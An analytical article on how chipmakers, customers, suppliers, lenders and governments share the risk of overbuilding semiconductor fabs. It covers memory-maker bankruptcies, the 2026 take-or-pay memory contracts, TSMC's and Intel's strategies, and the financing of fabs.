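Samsung has often kept investing when others stopped. It continued to build DRAM capacity during the mid-1980s slump, when Intel was leaving the business, and by the early 1990s it was the largest DRAM maker. In 2023 it spent 53 trillion won on capital investment, about the same as in 2022, despite losses in its chip division.

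The argument for building during a slump is that a fab opens about three years after construction starts, when rivals' investment cuts have probably created a shortage. A company that waits for high prices before building opens its fab when everyone else does and, on this view, suffers the losses it was trying to avoid by waiting.

Samsung's strategy of investing throughout the cycle requires money that weaker companies don't have. Infineon told investors that it also tried to do this, in the same report that recorded Qimonda's collapse. If every memory maker did so, there would be no shortage for the new fabs to fill.

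Spending through a slump doesn't always work, even for Samsung, and what a company builds probably matters as much as how much it spends. Part of Samsung's 2023 spending went to the foundry fab in Taylor, Texas, for which it struggled to find a large customer until Tesla signed a contract in 2025. SK Hynix cut its total investment but protected its work on HBM, and in early 2025 it passed Samsung in DRAM revenue for the first time.

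### What happens to the factories

A bankruptcy doesn't necessarily remove capacity from the market. Elpida kept making DRAM throughout its reorganisation. Micron then bought the company for $2.5 billion, of which $1.75 billion went to creditors over seven years, according to Venkatesh and Abbott in *Micron acquires bankrupt Elpida to consolidate DRAM market*. When the deal closed, Micron (2013) announced that the fabs in Hiroshima and Taiwan could make more than 185,000 wafers a month and raised its capacity by about 45%.

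Rivals would have gained more if Elpida's fabs had shut. When Elpida filed for bankruptcy, the research firm IHS iSuppli forecast that closing more than a quarter of its capacity would raise the average DRAM price by about 15% by the end of 2012. The fabs stayed open, but Elpida nearly stopped expanding. Its spending on fixed assets fell from ¥65 billion in the year of the filing to ¥17 billion in the next 11 months. A bankruptcy like this slows the growth of supply, which supports prices only later.

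Qimonda's fabs left the DRAM market. Evertiq's *Qimonda plans to sell off US facility* (2009) puts the cost of its fab in Richmond, Virginia, at about $3 billion and the fab's output at 38,000 wafers a month. Texas Instruments bought tools from Qimonda for $172 million (Semiconductor Digest, 2009) and moved them to a fab in Texas for analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and power.

The administrator in Dresden kept the clean room working for two years until a buyer appeared. Infineon had put the cost of the original 300-millimetre memory plant there at about €1.1 billion. In 2011 it bought back the buildings and remaining tools for €100.6 million (Infineon, 2011), and it later used the site for power chips. All About Industries reports that Dresden is now Infineon's largest production site.

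The two sales recovered about 6% and 9% of the original costs. The comparison is rough because the Richmond figure covers only tools and some of the Dresden tools may have been gone before the sale. But these low recoveries support the assumption that most of the money spent on a fab is sunk, especially in a general slump.

Texas Instruments has bought unwanted memory fabs more than once. *TI Expands Analog Production Capacity with Acquisition of Wafer Manufacturing Plant* (Shepard, 2010) reports that in 2010 it agreed to buy two from the Japanese arm of Spansion, a flash memory maker under court protection. In 2021 it agreed to buy a fab in Lehi, Utah, from Micron, which was healthy but no longer needed it. Texas Instruments expected underuse of the Lehi fab to cost it about $75 million a quarter in 2022, according to SemiAnalysis' *Micron Sells 3D X-Point Lehi, Utah Fab to Texas Instruments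 For $1.5B*.

### Toolmakers and parts suppliers

When memory makers cut investment, their suppliers lose sales. ASML's sales fell from almost €3 billion in 2008 to €1.6 billion in 2009. Sales at Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, fell from $8.1 billion in fiscal 2008 to $5.0 billion in fiscal 2009. Suppliers lose far more from lost orders than from a bankrupt customer's unpaid bills. Applied Materials was one of the largest trade creditors of Qimonda's Richmond subsidiary, with a claim of $9.9 million.

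Small companies that depend on one customer can fail when it does. Akita Elpida, a subsidiary that packaged Elpida's chips, relied on about ¥700 million a month from its parent and filed for bankruptcy on the same day as Elpida.

The bullwhip effect makes the swings larger for the toolmakers' own suppliers. Sales at Lam Research, an American toolmaker that sells heavily to memory makers, fell about 25% in 2023. Sales at Ichor, which makes gas delivery systems for Lam and other toolmakers, fell 37% that year.

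ASML's sales rose by 30% in 2023, when it had a long backlog of orders and Chinese chipmakers were buying as many machines as they could. A toolmaker like ASML, with no close rival and several years of orders, carries much less of the overbuild risk than a parts supplier with two or three large customers.

Parts suppliers therefore have good reason not to expand quickly in a boom. Under the newsvendor rule, a company whose contribution per part is only 25% more than the yearly cost of the capacity to make it should build capacity for only the 20th percentile of demand, well below the illustrative fab's 42nd. If the parts supplier doesn't expand, the toolmaker delivers late, which delays the fab even when the memory maker was willing to take the risk.

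### The dispute over the next glut

Most forecasters expect memory to stay scarce through 2027. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites forecasts of a shortage until at least 2027, and IDC expects shortages in key segments to last longer. Forecasters disagree about what will happen when the fabs now under construction open.

New capacity at SK Hynix's Yongin site in South Korea could add to supply from 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, plans 10 fabs, with most of the capacity due within two years. Charles Kau, a former president of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya, considers them a medium-term threat to DRAM contract prices (EconoTimes, *China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices*). Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune (2026)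 that this boom looks like a bigger version of the earlier ones.

The memory makers disagree. Micron expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the shortage could last until 2030. They know their customers' plans better than outsiders do, but they're also negotiating prices and multi-year contracts with those customers, who will pay more if they expect the shortage to last.

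Some arguments for a longer shortage are stronger than the makers' word. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM isn't a commodity. CNAS found that improvements in memory density, the number of bits that fit on a wafer, have stalled over the past decade. In 2008 memory makers could raise output by shrinking their chips as well as opening fabs. Now they depend more on new clean rooms, which take years to build and are hard to hide from rivals, so a glut should be easier to foresee.

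Supply discipline among Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron won't prevent a glut if a fourth company, CXMT, keeps building. CXMT has less existing output to protect than the three leaders, so it loses less when prices fall. It also has Chinese state backing and may value market share more than profit.

HBM could also make a glut worse. By CNAS's figures, each gigabyte of HBM that AI companies stopped buying would free enough wafers for three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If a quarter of DRAM wafers went into HBM and memory makers switched half of those back, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by 17% without any new fabs.

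A glut of ordinary DRAM in 2028 or 2029 seems quite likely, though a delay of a year or two in the new fabs or continued rapid growth in AI demand could prevent it. HBM is safer as long as AI companies keep buying. The three leaders would enter a slump with far more cash than Qimonda or Elpida had, so they would probably survive, but they might cut investment again as they did in 2023.

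## Contracts that move the risk to customers

In 2026 the memory makers used the shortage to get binding multi-year purchase commitments from customers, which they had rarely had before. These commitments move some of the overbuild risk from the company that builds the fab to the customer. How much risk moves depends on what the customer still owes if it no longer wants the chips.

### Five kinds of commitment

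Suppose two customers each plan to take half the output of the illustrative $20 billion fab for five years. One stops ordering on the day the fab opens, and the chipmaker can't find another buyer. At 50% of capacity and $20,000 a wafer, the fab's reported loss is $0.8 billion a year, or $4 billion over the five years.

If a chipmaker builds capacity on a customer's forecast alone and the demand doesn't arrive, the chipmaker bears the whole loss. A long-term agreement (LTA), or multi-year supply contract, doesn't reduce that loss if its terms don't bind the buyer. It may even increase the loss if the chipmaker treated it as a firm commitment and built a bigger fab than it would have on a forecast.

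A prepayment is money the customer pays before it receives any wafers. If this customer prepaid $3 billion and can't get it back, the five-year loss falls to $1 billion. If the chipmaker has to return the money, the prepayment is only an interest-free loan, which saves the chipmaker about $0.9 billion over five years at a 6% interest rate. A prepayment also protects the chipmaker less as time passes, because it is usually credited against the customer's orders, and a customer that leaves in the third year may have nothing left to forfeit.

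A take-or-pay contract makes the buyer pay for the agreed volume whether or not it takes the wafers. If the customer owes the usual contribution of $16,000 for each wafer it refuses, the chipmaker earns the same $4 billion a year as it would with a full fab. If the customer owes the full $20,000, the chipmaker earns $5.2 billion and is better off when the customer refuses the wafers. Buyers have good reason to bargain for the lower charge, or for the right to take the wafers later.

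The customer can also own some of the factory's equipment. Chip designers already do this on a small scale when they buy test machines and place them with a packaging contractor. Suppose the customer bought half the fab's tools for $7.5 billion and in return paid $5,000 less per wafer. When the fab is full, the chipmaker earns the same as before. If the customer leaves, the chipmaker still pays to run a half-empty building, but it has $7.5 billion less to recover and makes a small profit.

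| What the customer gave | Chipmaker's own money in the fab | Five-year profit at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | $20bn | −$4.0bn |
| Non-binding LTA | $20bn | −$4.0bn |
| Prepayment of $3bn that it can't get back | $17bn | −$1.0bn |
| Half of the tools | $12.5bn | $3.5bn |
| Take-or-pay at $16,000 a wafer | $20bn | $20.0bn |

Take-or-pay contracts look by far the best for the chipmaker, but only if the customer pays. Money already received and tools already bought don't depend on whether the customer is honest or solvent five years later.

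A customer may accept these terms because a missing chip costs it more than it costs the chipmaker. In the newsvendor example, with expected demand of 1 million wafers and a standard deviation of 300,000, the chipmaker built capacity for 937,000 wafers. Suppose each wafer is worth $60,000 to the customers who need it. They then gain on average by committing to buy wafers at $20,000 each as long as the chance of needing the last one is above a third, which is true up to about 1.13 million wafers. If they sign take-or-pay contracts for that amount, the chipmaker can safely build a fifth more capacity than it would have at its own risk.

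### The memory contracts of 2026

Until recently, memory makers sold almost everything on short contracts. Micron's accounts for fiscal 2025, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*, show $143 million of obligations to customers beyond one year, against $37.4 billion of chip sales that year. Micron did have "long-term agreements", but 박 reports that its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told a technology forum in August 2026 that the name was wrong. He described them as handshake deals, which lasted 12 months and didn't oblige customers to buy.

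Micron said in its March 2026 *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* that it was working on "strategic customer agreements" with specific multi-year commitments. By June it had signed 16. Micron (2026) said in its results that the agreements would make its performance more durable and predictable. It gave the terms on a call with analysts, transcribed in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*.

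- Four of the customers were very large, three were medium-sized and the other nine were smaller companies in the car industry. Hsiao (2026), in *Micron locks in automotive supply agreements as vehicle tech grows smarter*, names Denso, Harman and Hyundai Mobis among the car suppliers.
- Most agreements run from 2026 to the end of 2030, but the car agreements generally last three years. Together they cover about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over the period.
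- All are take-or-pay, with binding commitments to buy specific volumes.
- The largest agreements generally have a price floor, and a ceiling at the market price of the second quarter of 2026 for existing products. The price moves with the market between the two, with a reset every quarter according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*.
- Customers committed $22 billion in support of their promises, about $18 billion of it as cash deposits and the rest as letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer doesn't.

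By the end of September Micron had 26 agreements, and the customers' financial commitments had risen to $32 billion. Micron expected the agreements to cover more than 35% of its revenue until 2030, according to 鲍 (2026) in *美光电话会*, a Chinese report and transcript of the September call. Some of the agreements now run to 2031.

Samsung planned to put 60% to 70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity under long-term contracts, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*. Its contracts last five years and roll forward, so a contract to 2030 becomes a contract to 2031 a year later. By late July it had signed with five of the largest data-centre companies and was close to signing with five AI customers. The contracts include price floors for commodity products and advance payments, about a quarter of which Samsung had received. Samsung's total advances from customers rose by 70.4% in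 the first half of the year, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*.

SK Hynix concluded talks with about ten customers on contracts that usually run for five years, and it set the price, deposit and structure separately for each customer and product. Much of its business is high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for a few AI companies, especially Nvidia, so a standard contract would probably have suited it less well than individual terms.

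| | Micron | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Over 35% of revenue to 2030 | 60–70% of capacity (planned) | Ten or so customers |
| Usual length | To the end of 2030 | Five years, rolling | Five years |
| Price | Mostly a floor and a ceiling | Floor for commodity products | Varies |
| Money up front | $32bn, mostly cash deposits | Advance payments | Varies |

Micron's contracts look stricter than Samsung's and SK Hynix's because Micron has published much more about them. They may be stricter, but the other two companies could have similar terms that they haven't disclosed.

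### How much Micron's contracts protect

Micron reports the least that customers owe under the agreements, counting only the minimum volumes at the minimum prices. In June this "minimum contractually enforceable revenue", as S&P Global (2026) describes it, was about $100 billion from 14 of the 16 agreements. On the June call, Timothy Arcuri of UBS calculated that this was only about $20 billion a year, far below Micron's current sales. Mehrotra answered that actual revenue would be much higher, which is true if the boom continues but doesn't protect Micron in a glut.

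The September total was about $150 billion, or roughly $35 billion a year until the end of 2030. These minimum payments equal only about a sixth of Micron's sales at the pace of its latest quarter, but they alone would roughly cover its production costs, research and overheads, which ran at about $33 billion a year in the quarter to May 2026. Micron had no such minimum payments to rely on in 2023.

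The minimum payments would not also pay for Micron's new fabs. The company planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, mostly because of construction. Its finance chief, Mark Murphy, justified the spending partly by pointing to what the contracts showed about demand. So the contracts seem to be increasing investment, but Micron is also relying on a good deal of income that nobody has promised.

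Most of the agreements also end in 2030. Micron expects the first wafers from its second new Idaho fab in late 2028 and from its first New York fab in 2030, so the New York fab will need new contracts or ordinary sales to recover nearly all of its cost. Even two years of contracts helps a fab. If customers paid for the illustrative fab's full output for two years, and it then ran half full for three years at $14,000 a wafer, it would make $0.2 billion over the five years. Without the contracts, it would lose $13 billion if it ran half full at that price for all five years.

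The price floor is the most valuable term, because a memory maker can usually sell its chips at the market price without help. Micron said margins at the floor would be well above its best quarterly margin in any past cycle, which Krish Sankar, an analyst on the call, put at about 62%. Its gross margin in the quarter to May was 84.9%. If the cost per chip stays the same, the price would have to fall by about 60% to bring the margin down to 62%, so the floor must be above 40% of that quarter's price. The price could still fall steeply before reaching the floor. About a quarter of the expected revenue from the 26 agreements has no price floor, because Micron and the customers will negotiate those prices periodically according to the market.

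In exchange, Micron gave up some of the profit it would make if the shortage got worse. This is a fair trade for a company about to spend so much on fabs. Customers who build servers or cars also gain from knowing the most they will have to pay for memory.

The role of the deposits is less clear. Fortune (2026) says that customers who walk away don't get their money back. When Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked on the June call what would happen to the cash if a customer cancelled, Murphy didn't confirm this. He said that the deposits were not prepayments, that they reflected a shared commitment to perform, and that Micron would return them as customers fulfilled the agreements, mostly in the second half of the term. Losing the deposit would be the natural penalty for breaking a take-or-pay contract, and it would be odd for Micron to ask for so much money without that penalty. But the protection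 shrinks as Micron returns the cash, in the same years that most forecasters who expect a glut predict it will come.

Micron can spend its customers' $18 billion of deposits while it holds them. At an interest rate of 5%, that is worth about $0.9 billion a year if Micron pays the customers no interest. The customers take on a risk, because a depositor may become one more creditor if the chipmaker fails, as Renesas did when Wolfspeed failed. Micron, which had $24 billion more cash than debt in May, is unlikely to fail.

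### Do the contracts hold in a glut?

Mehrotra stressed in August that the agreements contain no exit clause. Memory has stayed scarce since the first agreement, so no customer has yet had a strong reason to look for one. The agreements will be tested when the market price drops well below the floor.

Suppose a customer has three years left on a contract for 300,000 wafers a year at a fixed $20,000 each, and the market price falls to $12,000. Keeping the contract would cost the customer $7.2 billion more than buying on the market. If it had put down a deposit of 20% of what it still owes, about the ratio of Micron's deposits and guarantees to its minimum revenue, it would forfeit $3.6 billion by leaving. A court could order the customer to pay the rest, but that takes years and the chipmaker needs the cash during the slump, so both sides have a reason to settle for an amount in between. A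 looser contract guarantees the chipmaker less revenue but is more likely to last. With a price floor of $14,000 instead of a fixed price, for example, the customer would overpay by only $1.8 billion and would do better to stay.

Past contracts mostly ended in a settlement in which the customer paid to buy less. In December 2012 AMD, which designs processors, couldn't use all the wafers it had agreed to buy from GlobalFoundries, the foundry that had taken over its fabs. The two companies cut AMD's purchases for that quarter from about $500 million to $115 million, and AMD agreed to pay $320 million for the change. Smaller settlements followed the pandemic shortage, during which chip designers had signed long-term agreements with foundries at high prices. Himax, a Taiwanese designer of display chips, reported in 2023 that it had paid to end some of its foundry agreements early. In both cases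 the foundries received some compensation, but the contracts didn't keep their tools busy.

Suppliers sometimes choose not to enforce orders even when the contract allows it. During the 2021 shortage, Microchip, an American company that makes simple processors for cars and machinery, introduced a programme of orders that customers could not cancel. When customers had too much stock in 2023, Microchip let many of them delay deliveries, and it ended the programme in early 2024. Its sales fell by 42% in the year to March 2025. A supplier that enforces every order may get its money but lose its place in the customer's next product, or leave the customer with so much stock that it orders nothing for a year.

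Memory makers have particular reason to protect their customer relationships, because a handful of hyperscalers buy so much of their output. Four very large customers account for much of Micron's first group of agreements. If one of them asked for relief in 2029, Micron would consider its share of that customer's HBM orders for 2031. The customer would also hesitate to damage its relationship with one of only three large suppliers, given how hard memory was to get in 2026. In 2012 AMD had no other supplier for many of its chips, which may be why GlobalFoundries recovered as much as it did.

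Even a court victory is worth little to a supplier if the buyer is bankrupt. When polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, was scarce in the 2000s, panel makers signed long take-or-pay contracts for it, and then the price collapsed. In 2016 an American court ordered a subsidiary of SolarWorld, a German panel maker, to pay the supplier Hemlock nearly $800 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

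Buyers may fail just when the chipmaker needs them to pay. Suppose a take-or-pay contract is worth $4.8 billion a year to a half-empty fab, and the buyer has a 10% chance of failing over the life of the contract but a 40% chance if AI demand slumps. The contract's expected value in a slump is then $2.9 billion a year, rather than the $4.3 billion implied by the average risk. The largest cloud companies could pay through almost any slump. AI companies that depend on investors' money are much weaker, especially if some of that money is loans from their suppliers. Letters of credit reduce the risk because a bank has to pay if the buyer can't.

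Price resets can weaken a contract even when both sides honor it. According to 박, the parties to memory contracts generally renegotiate the price every year or half-year, with a floor or a limit on how far it can move, rather than fixing it for five years. If a contract lets the price fall by up to 15% every six months, the price can nearly halve in two years. The limit slows the fall, which gives the chipmaker time to cut spending, but only a floor keeps the price from falling further.

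In a slump, Samsung's rolling contracts would give it early notice that a customer expects to need less. A worried customer will probably refuse to extend its contract for another year, but the contract will still have about four years left. Samsung could then stop building new capacity before the contract ended.

박 quotes Bank of America's view that long-term contracts will make memory prices structurally less volatile. That is probably right for the chips under contract, but the rest of the market may become more volatile. Suppose 65% of memory is under contract, in line with Samsung's plan, and total demand falls by 20%. Buyers would still take the chips they have to pay for, so the entire cut would fall on the other 35%, where demand would drop by 57%. Buyers with more contracted chips than they need could also resell them, pushing the market price down further. A memory maker with few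 contracts would suffer badly. The gap between contracted customers' floor price and the market price would also widen, increasing the pressure to renegotiate.

The contracts are still better evidence of demand than ordinary orders, because they make double ordering expensive, but they don't show that a customer's forecast is right. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes how widely AI and cloud companies have been signing them. If the hyperscalers have all overestimated demand for AI, they have all committed to buying too much memory, and the memory makers would lose less than in earlier gluts because the hyperscalers would lose more.

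### Why TSMC relies on planning

During the shortage of 2021 and 2022, TSMC received several billion dollars from customers to hold capacity for them, listed in its accounts as "temporary receipts from customers". But it has announced nothing like the memory makers' five-year take-or-pay contracts to support its current expansion, although idle tools are a greater risk for a foundry than for a memory maker.

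TSMC relies instead on knowing its customers' plans. According to 张, TSMC told analysts in October 2026 that it could already see customers' product roadmaps and production plans several years ahead, because leading-edge chips take so long to design and bring into production. These customers can't easily move their designs to another foundry, so they might order less in a slump but would return when demand recovered. Memory makers need contracts to tie customers to them in this way.

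TSMC also doesn't need the money. It had about $126 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, after spending $13.8 billion on capex in the quarter. It also benefits from being able to move capacity between customers. A customer with a take-or-pay contract would have a claim on particular wafers, and TSMC would have to buy out that claim before reassigning them.

Good customer relationships don't cover the costs of an idle fab, however. If TSMC's customers all cut their orders by half, it would be in the position shown in the first row of the table of commitments. It accepts this risk on a very large scale. In October it had nearly 20 fabs under construction and had just decided to build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, even though it normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target.

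TSMC could probably get binding terms if it asked for them. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who thought the company was asserting its bargaining power increasingly openly on its October call. Since customers are short of chips and TSMC is uncertain about future demand, exchanging take-or-pay commitments for more capacity looks attractive to both. But TSMC may judge that tough terms now would push customers towards Intel or Samsung later, which would be consistent with its refusal to raise prices sharply.

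Some of the risk may have moved to customers through contracts that TSMC doesn't describe. Nvidia, for example, reported $50.3 billion of commitments to buy inventory and reserve capacity from its suppliers in October 2025. It didn't say how much of this was for TSMC, or what it would owe if it cancelled.

### Intel's 14A and the Terafab

In July 2025, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that there would be "no more blank checks" and that the company would invest in 14A, its next leading-edge node, only on the basis of confirmed customer commitments. In its quarterly filing, Intel warned that it might pause or abandon 14A if it couldn't win a significant outside customer. It had reason to be cautious, because it had already paid for fabs and tools that it then didn't need.

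Customers want to see a working process before they commit, but Intel wants commitments before it pays for the capacity. Intel can partly solve this by developing the process first, which costs much less than equipping fabs for it, and letting customers try test chips. In January 2026 Tan expected customers to start making firm decisions in the second half of the year and continue into the first half of 2027. Intel's spending on equipment was higher by July 2026, but this is weak evidence that 14A has the commitments Tan asked for, because Intel's rising sales were enough to justify the increase.

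A forecast or a non-binding long-term agreement would leave Intel with the whole loss on a half-empty 14A fab. A take-or-pay contract with a strong buyer would shift most of that loss to the buyer, who would take a large risk on a process that has never run in volume. Intel would probably have to promise that the process would work on time and let the buyer cancel if it didn't.

The most complete way to move the risk to customers is for the customer to build the factory, as Elon Musk's companies have proposed. In November 2025 Musk told Tesla's shareholders that even in the best case its suppliers would not make enough chips, and that Tesla might have to build a "terafab". The plan later grew to include SpaceX. In April 2026 Intel announced that it was joining the project, and Musk said the project planned to use Intel's 14A process. This is an important statement of intent, but it does not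 by itself bind Musk's companies.

By October TSMC was in talks about the project too. According to 张, Wei said TSMC was discussing with Terafab, a customer planning to build a fab, whether it could use the capacity. When an analyst asked who would own and operate the fabs, Wei said various arrangements were possible but TSMC had to run them. TSMC was also studying Texas as a site for its own expansion, and Wei said he did not intend to leave business to others.

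If Musk's companies owned such a fab and paid TSMC a fee to run it, the companies would bear the loss from idle tools. For the illustrative fab at half use, that would be $0.8 billion a year plus TSMC's fee. TSMC would lose little except the scarce engineers it had sent there. It would also keep control of its process and stop a large customer from helping Intel become a stronger rival.

A customer that built its own fab would lose the main benefit of a foundry, which is that it pools demand from many customers, and would bear the full cost of errors in its own forecast. Musk's companies could sell spare wafers to others, but in a slump they would compete with other half-empty fabs, and outside designers might not want to depend on a rival's fab.

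Owning the fab makes sense for a customer that is much more confident about demand than the foundries are, or that loses far more from a shortage. But ownership doesn't make the fab open sooner, since a company that has never run one can hardly expect to build it faster than TSMC. A Terafab begun in 2026 would be unlikely to reach full output before 2029, and its owner would be betting on the same distant demand as TSMC, with fewer other customers to fall back on.

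## How shareholders, lenders and governments weigh the risk

Any risk that customers don't take on falls on whoever paid for the fab. Chipmakers pay for most new capacity out of their own profits, which belong to their shareholders. Lenders, investment firms and governments provide the rest, and each has something different to gain or lose.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose the illustrative $20 billion fab is a separate company that borrows half the cost, as in the earlier example, through a five-year loan at 6%. Its shareholders put in the other $10 billion. The table shows the total cash over those five years, assuming the fab is worth nothing afterwards. The last column matters most to a government that wants a secure supply of chips.

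| Demand | Cash from the fab | Shareholders' gain | Lenders' gain | Capacity at home (wafers a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom: full at $30,000 a wafer | $70bn | $48.2bn | $1.8bn | 600,000 |
| Good: full at $20,000 | $40bn | $18.2bn | $1.8bn | 600,000 |
| Weak: half full at $20,000 | $16bn | −$5.8bn | $1.8bn | 600,000 |
| Bad: half full at $14,000 | $7bn | −$10.0bn | −$3.0bn | 600,000 |

The lenders earn $1.8 billion whether the fab does very well or rather badly, so they care mainly about the chance of the bad case, in which the fab's cash doesn't cover its debt payments. They also consider how much they could sell the fab for. The Qimonda sales recovered 6% to 9% of the original cost. At 8%, the lenders would get back another $1.6 billion in the bad case and still lose $1.4 billion.

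If the good and bad cases are equally likely, on average the shareholders gain $4.1 billion and the lenders lose $0.6 billion. The lenders would need 10% interest to break even.

Debt can therefore encourage shareholders to take risks, because they share the loss with lenders but keep the extra profit. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this incentive in 1976. It is modest here, since at 6% interest shareholders would want to build if the good case had at least a 35% chance, compared with 39% if they paid for the whole fab themselves.

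Once a company is in trouble, debt has the opposite effect, as Stewart Myers showed in 1977. Suppose that in the bad case, spending $1 billion to convert some of the fab's tools would bring in an extra $2.5 billion. The company already owes its lenders at least $4.8 billion more than it can pay, so they would take all $2.5 billion. The shareholders have no reason to put in the $1 billion, although the conversion is worthwhile.

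Large chipmakers mostly borrow as whole companies, so a lender to TSMC can rely on the income from all its fabs. The table better fits a company like Wolfspeed, whose creditors ended up with nearly all its shares.

A government with no money in the fab has the same domestic capacity in every row, 600,000 wafers a year. It loses that capacity only if the owner closes the fab or sells the tools, so it may prefer a half-empty fab at home to a full one abroad.

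### Paying for fabs out of profits

In 2025 TSMC's operations generated about NT$1 trillion more cash than it spent on capex. It paid NT$467 billion of this in dividends, according to TSMC, leaving more than NT$500 billion (about $17 billion). Its year-end cash and securities could have paid for four of the illustrative fabs, with $18 billion left over.

A lack of money didn't limit TSMC's expansion that year. The Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix also have plenty of cash, together holding more than 329 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix Cash Hits $223B*). Some of this came from customers. Samsung had 23.6 trillion won of contract liabilities in June, mostly linked to advance payments (박, 2026, *삼성전자 계약부채 8.5조 급증…글로벌 고객, 메모리 '선점'*).

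These companies may have been willing to build but unable to spend the money any faster. 박 reports that in October TSMC described the supply of chipmaking tools as tight.

A company with enough cash for a fab may also decide not to build it because the return is too low. TSMC aims for a return on equity in the high twenties "through the cycle". If it required 25% a year from the illustrative fab, the fab would have to run at 94% of capacity for five years or 75% for ten, compared with 72% and 51% at a required return of 10%. TSMC's target is an average for the whole company, so it may accept less from a new fab. But a chipmaker with a high target will build less than one that only needs to recover its investment.

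Intel, by contrast, is limited by finance. In 2025 it spent $8 billion more on plant and equipment than its operations generated, so it needed outside money. Investors hesitate to provide that money partly because Intel's new fabs may stand half empty, so a shortage of finance can itself result from overbuild risk.

### The share falls of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, Samsung's shares fell 7.7% and SK Hynix's 8.8% during trading, according to the Associated Press (Chan, 2026, *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 7% on semiconductor share sell-off*). Micron had lost 3.9% the day before. The Korean market recovered a little and closed down just over 5% (Yonhap, 2026, *Seoul shares dip over 5% on tech sell-off*). The main Korean index, in which Samsung and SK Hynix have a large weight, lost 20.7% over seven trading days from 6 to 15 October (Yonhap, 2026, *Seoul shares open lower after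 rebound amid AI concerns*).

Hindustan Times' *Why are Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung stocks falling?* (2026) attributes the fall in all three companies' shares mainly to investors' worries about CXMT's progress on a new memory design. Chan also mentions unease about the AI boom, and Yonhap adds concern about inflation.

Shares in SK Hynix and Samsung fell again on 6 November and were down 10.3% and 8.0% respectively during trading. Park (2026), in *AI investment fears spark panic selling in Samsung, SK hynix*, attributes this to fear that AI investment was near its peak. Lee (2026), in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, reports that by 20 November both companies had lost about a third of their market value in three months.

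Memory analyst Jim Handy told Lee he expects prices to fall back to 2024 levels at some point. He said the shortage exists because companies planned today's output around demand forecasts from two years ago, which turned out too low. If AI companies cut their spending, he thinks memory makers' gross margins could drop from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters. If costs per chip stayed the same, that would require prices to fall by about 80%. By one measure, DRAM prices fell by 85% in 2007. Micron's new price floors would protect part of its sales from such a fall.

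A lower share price can discourage a company from building fabs in two main ways. If the company needs to sell new shares, a one-third fall in the price means selling 50% more of them to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. Shareholders who expect a glut may also press managers to pay out cash instead of spending it on fabs, and managers who own shares have a personal financial reason to listen.

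Samsung and SK Hynix have enough cash that they don't need to sell shares, so only the second kind of pressure affects them much. TSMC didn't cut its investment plans that autumn, but its shares fell only 1.6% on 13 October, so this is weak evidence of how a chipmaker responds to a large fall in its share price.

Managers also have to work out what a fall in the share price means. Suppose investors think a memory maker would be worth $600 billion if the boom continued and $200 billion in a glut. If they put the chance of a glut at 20%, they would value the company at $520 billion. If they raised that chance to 63%, its value would fall by a third. Its value would also fall by a third if investors based it on steadily growing dividends and the gap between their required return and the dividend growth rate widened from four percentage points to six.

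In the first case, the company should probably build less. In the second, the chip market hasn't changed, but a higher required return still makes a new fab harder to justify. Investors were worried about both in October, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how likely they thought a glut was.

### Selling part of a fab

In August 2022 Intel and Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, agreed to build two fabs in Arizona. They planned to invest up to $30 billion, of which Intel would pay 51% and Brookfield 49%. Intel would run the fabs and have the right to buy all their output. In June 2024 Apollo paid about $11 billion for its stake in the Fab 34 company. Intel said this money cost it less than raising equity.

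Unlike ordinary shareholders, Brookfield and Apollo had some protection against an empty fab. Intel had to keep production in Arizona above a minimum level or pay penalties, and in Ireland it had to buy a minimum volume of wafers or pay damages. The $755 million Intel lost over the delay to Fab 34 came from commitments of this kind.

Such promises can leave the chipmaker worse off in a slump than if it had paid for the fab alone. Suppose an investment firm buys 49% of the illustrative fab for $9.8 billion, and the chipmaker guarantees the firm at least the income it would receive if the fab were 80% full. The fab then runs half full for five years at $20,000 a wafer. The firm's share of the cash is $7.8 billion, so the chipmaker pays it another $7.1 billion. The firm makes a profit of $5.1 billion and the chipmaker loses $9.1 billion. If the chipmaker had paid for the whole fab itself, it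 would have lost $4 billion.

The chipmaker may still want the deal because it frees $9.8 billion for other projects. But it gives up part of the profit if the fab is full, and would lose more on a half-empty fab than it would have as the sole owner. A deal like this solves a shortage of cash but doesn't reduce the chipmaker's overbuild risk. The investment firm loses only if the chipmaker can't pay, which would leave the firm owning nearly half of a specialised plant in a bad market.

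### Lending money to customers

A chipmaker can also use its own money to support demand by lending to its customers, investing in them or guaranteeing their debts. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, reports that the Korean chip industry was discussing such support for AI customers in early November. This support could protect future orders, but it would expose Samsung and SK Hynix to the risks of their customers' investments.

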